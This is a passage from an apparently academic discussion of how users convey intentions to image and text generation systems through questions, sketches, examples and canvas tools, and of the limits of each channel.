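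Questions also improve only the details they cover. One participant began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds, the system's 160-word prompt covered the murals, the floor, the stone around the fireplace and the lights under the furniture, but it included no measurements and did not specify which wall the bed stood against. Choosing one of five options conveys at most 2.3 bits, so ten such answers could not have supplied the 66 bits that specify the positions of five pieces of furniture. A user can give both the position and the size of a piece by drawing one box on a plan.

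When the assistants trained on photographs could choose how many questions to ask, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

### Unformed intentions and goals without a picture

Drawing a box for the desk shows where a person wants it only if they have already decided. Someone who hasn't decided can still draw one, and the system will then follow an arbitrary placement.

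Tools for such users give them something to react to. A participant in the study with illustrated options said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". *reComposer* (2026) shows users the assumptions a model will make, for example about the visual style or the age and appearance of characters, so that they can reconsider them before it draws. In *ImaginationVellum*, Marquardt, Roseway and colleagues (2025) let users arrange images, notes and drawings on a canvas, where nearby items influence each new picture. A stroke across the canvas can produce a row of variations that are increasingly different from the original. The system favors sketch-like pictures because unfinished drawings leave room for new ideas.

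These tools may change what people want, which makes it hard to measure whether they close the specification gap. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written a paragraph. The two groups judged the test cases in much the same way. Participants had five minutes of conversation and saw no attractive pictures, so the result may not apply to image generation.

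Most of the added channels also work only for things that can be drawn. A user cannot sketch a prohibition, or an instruction that a travel assistant should mention the weather only when it matters. Users with such goals have to rely on words or examples.

Examples can help people convey a rule, much as drawing a box helps them convey a position, because people can recognise what they want without being able to formulate it. In the email task, participants could immediately answer GPT-4's question about whether the program should accept addresses such as "user_name-123@example.org". But each answer covers only one address, and the model still has to guess the rule for the rest.
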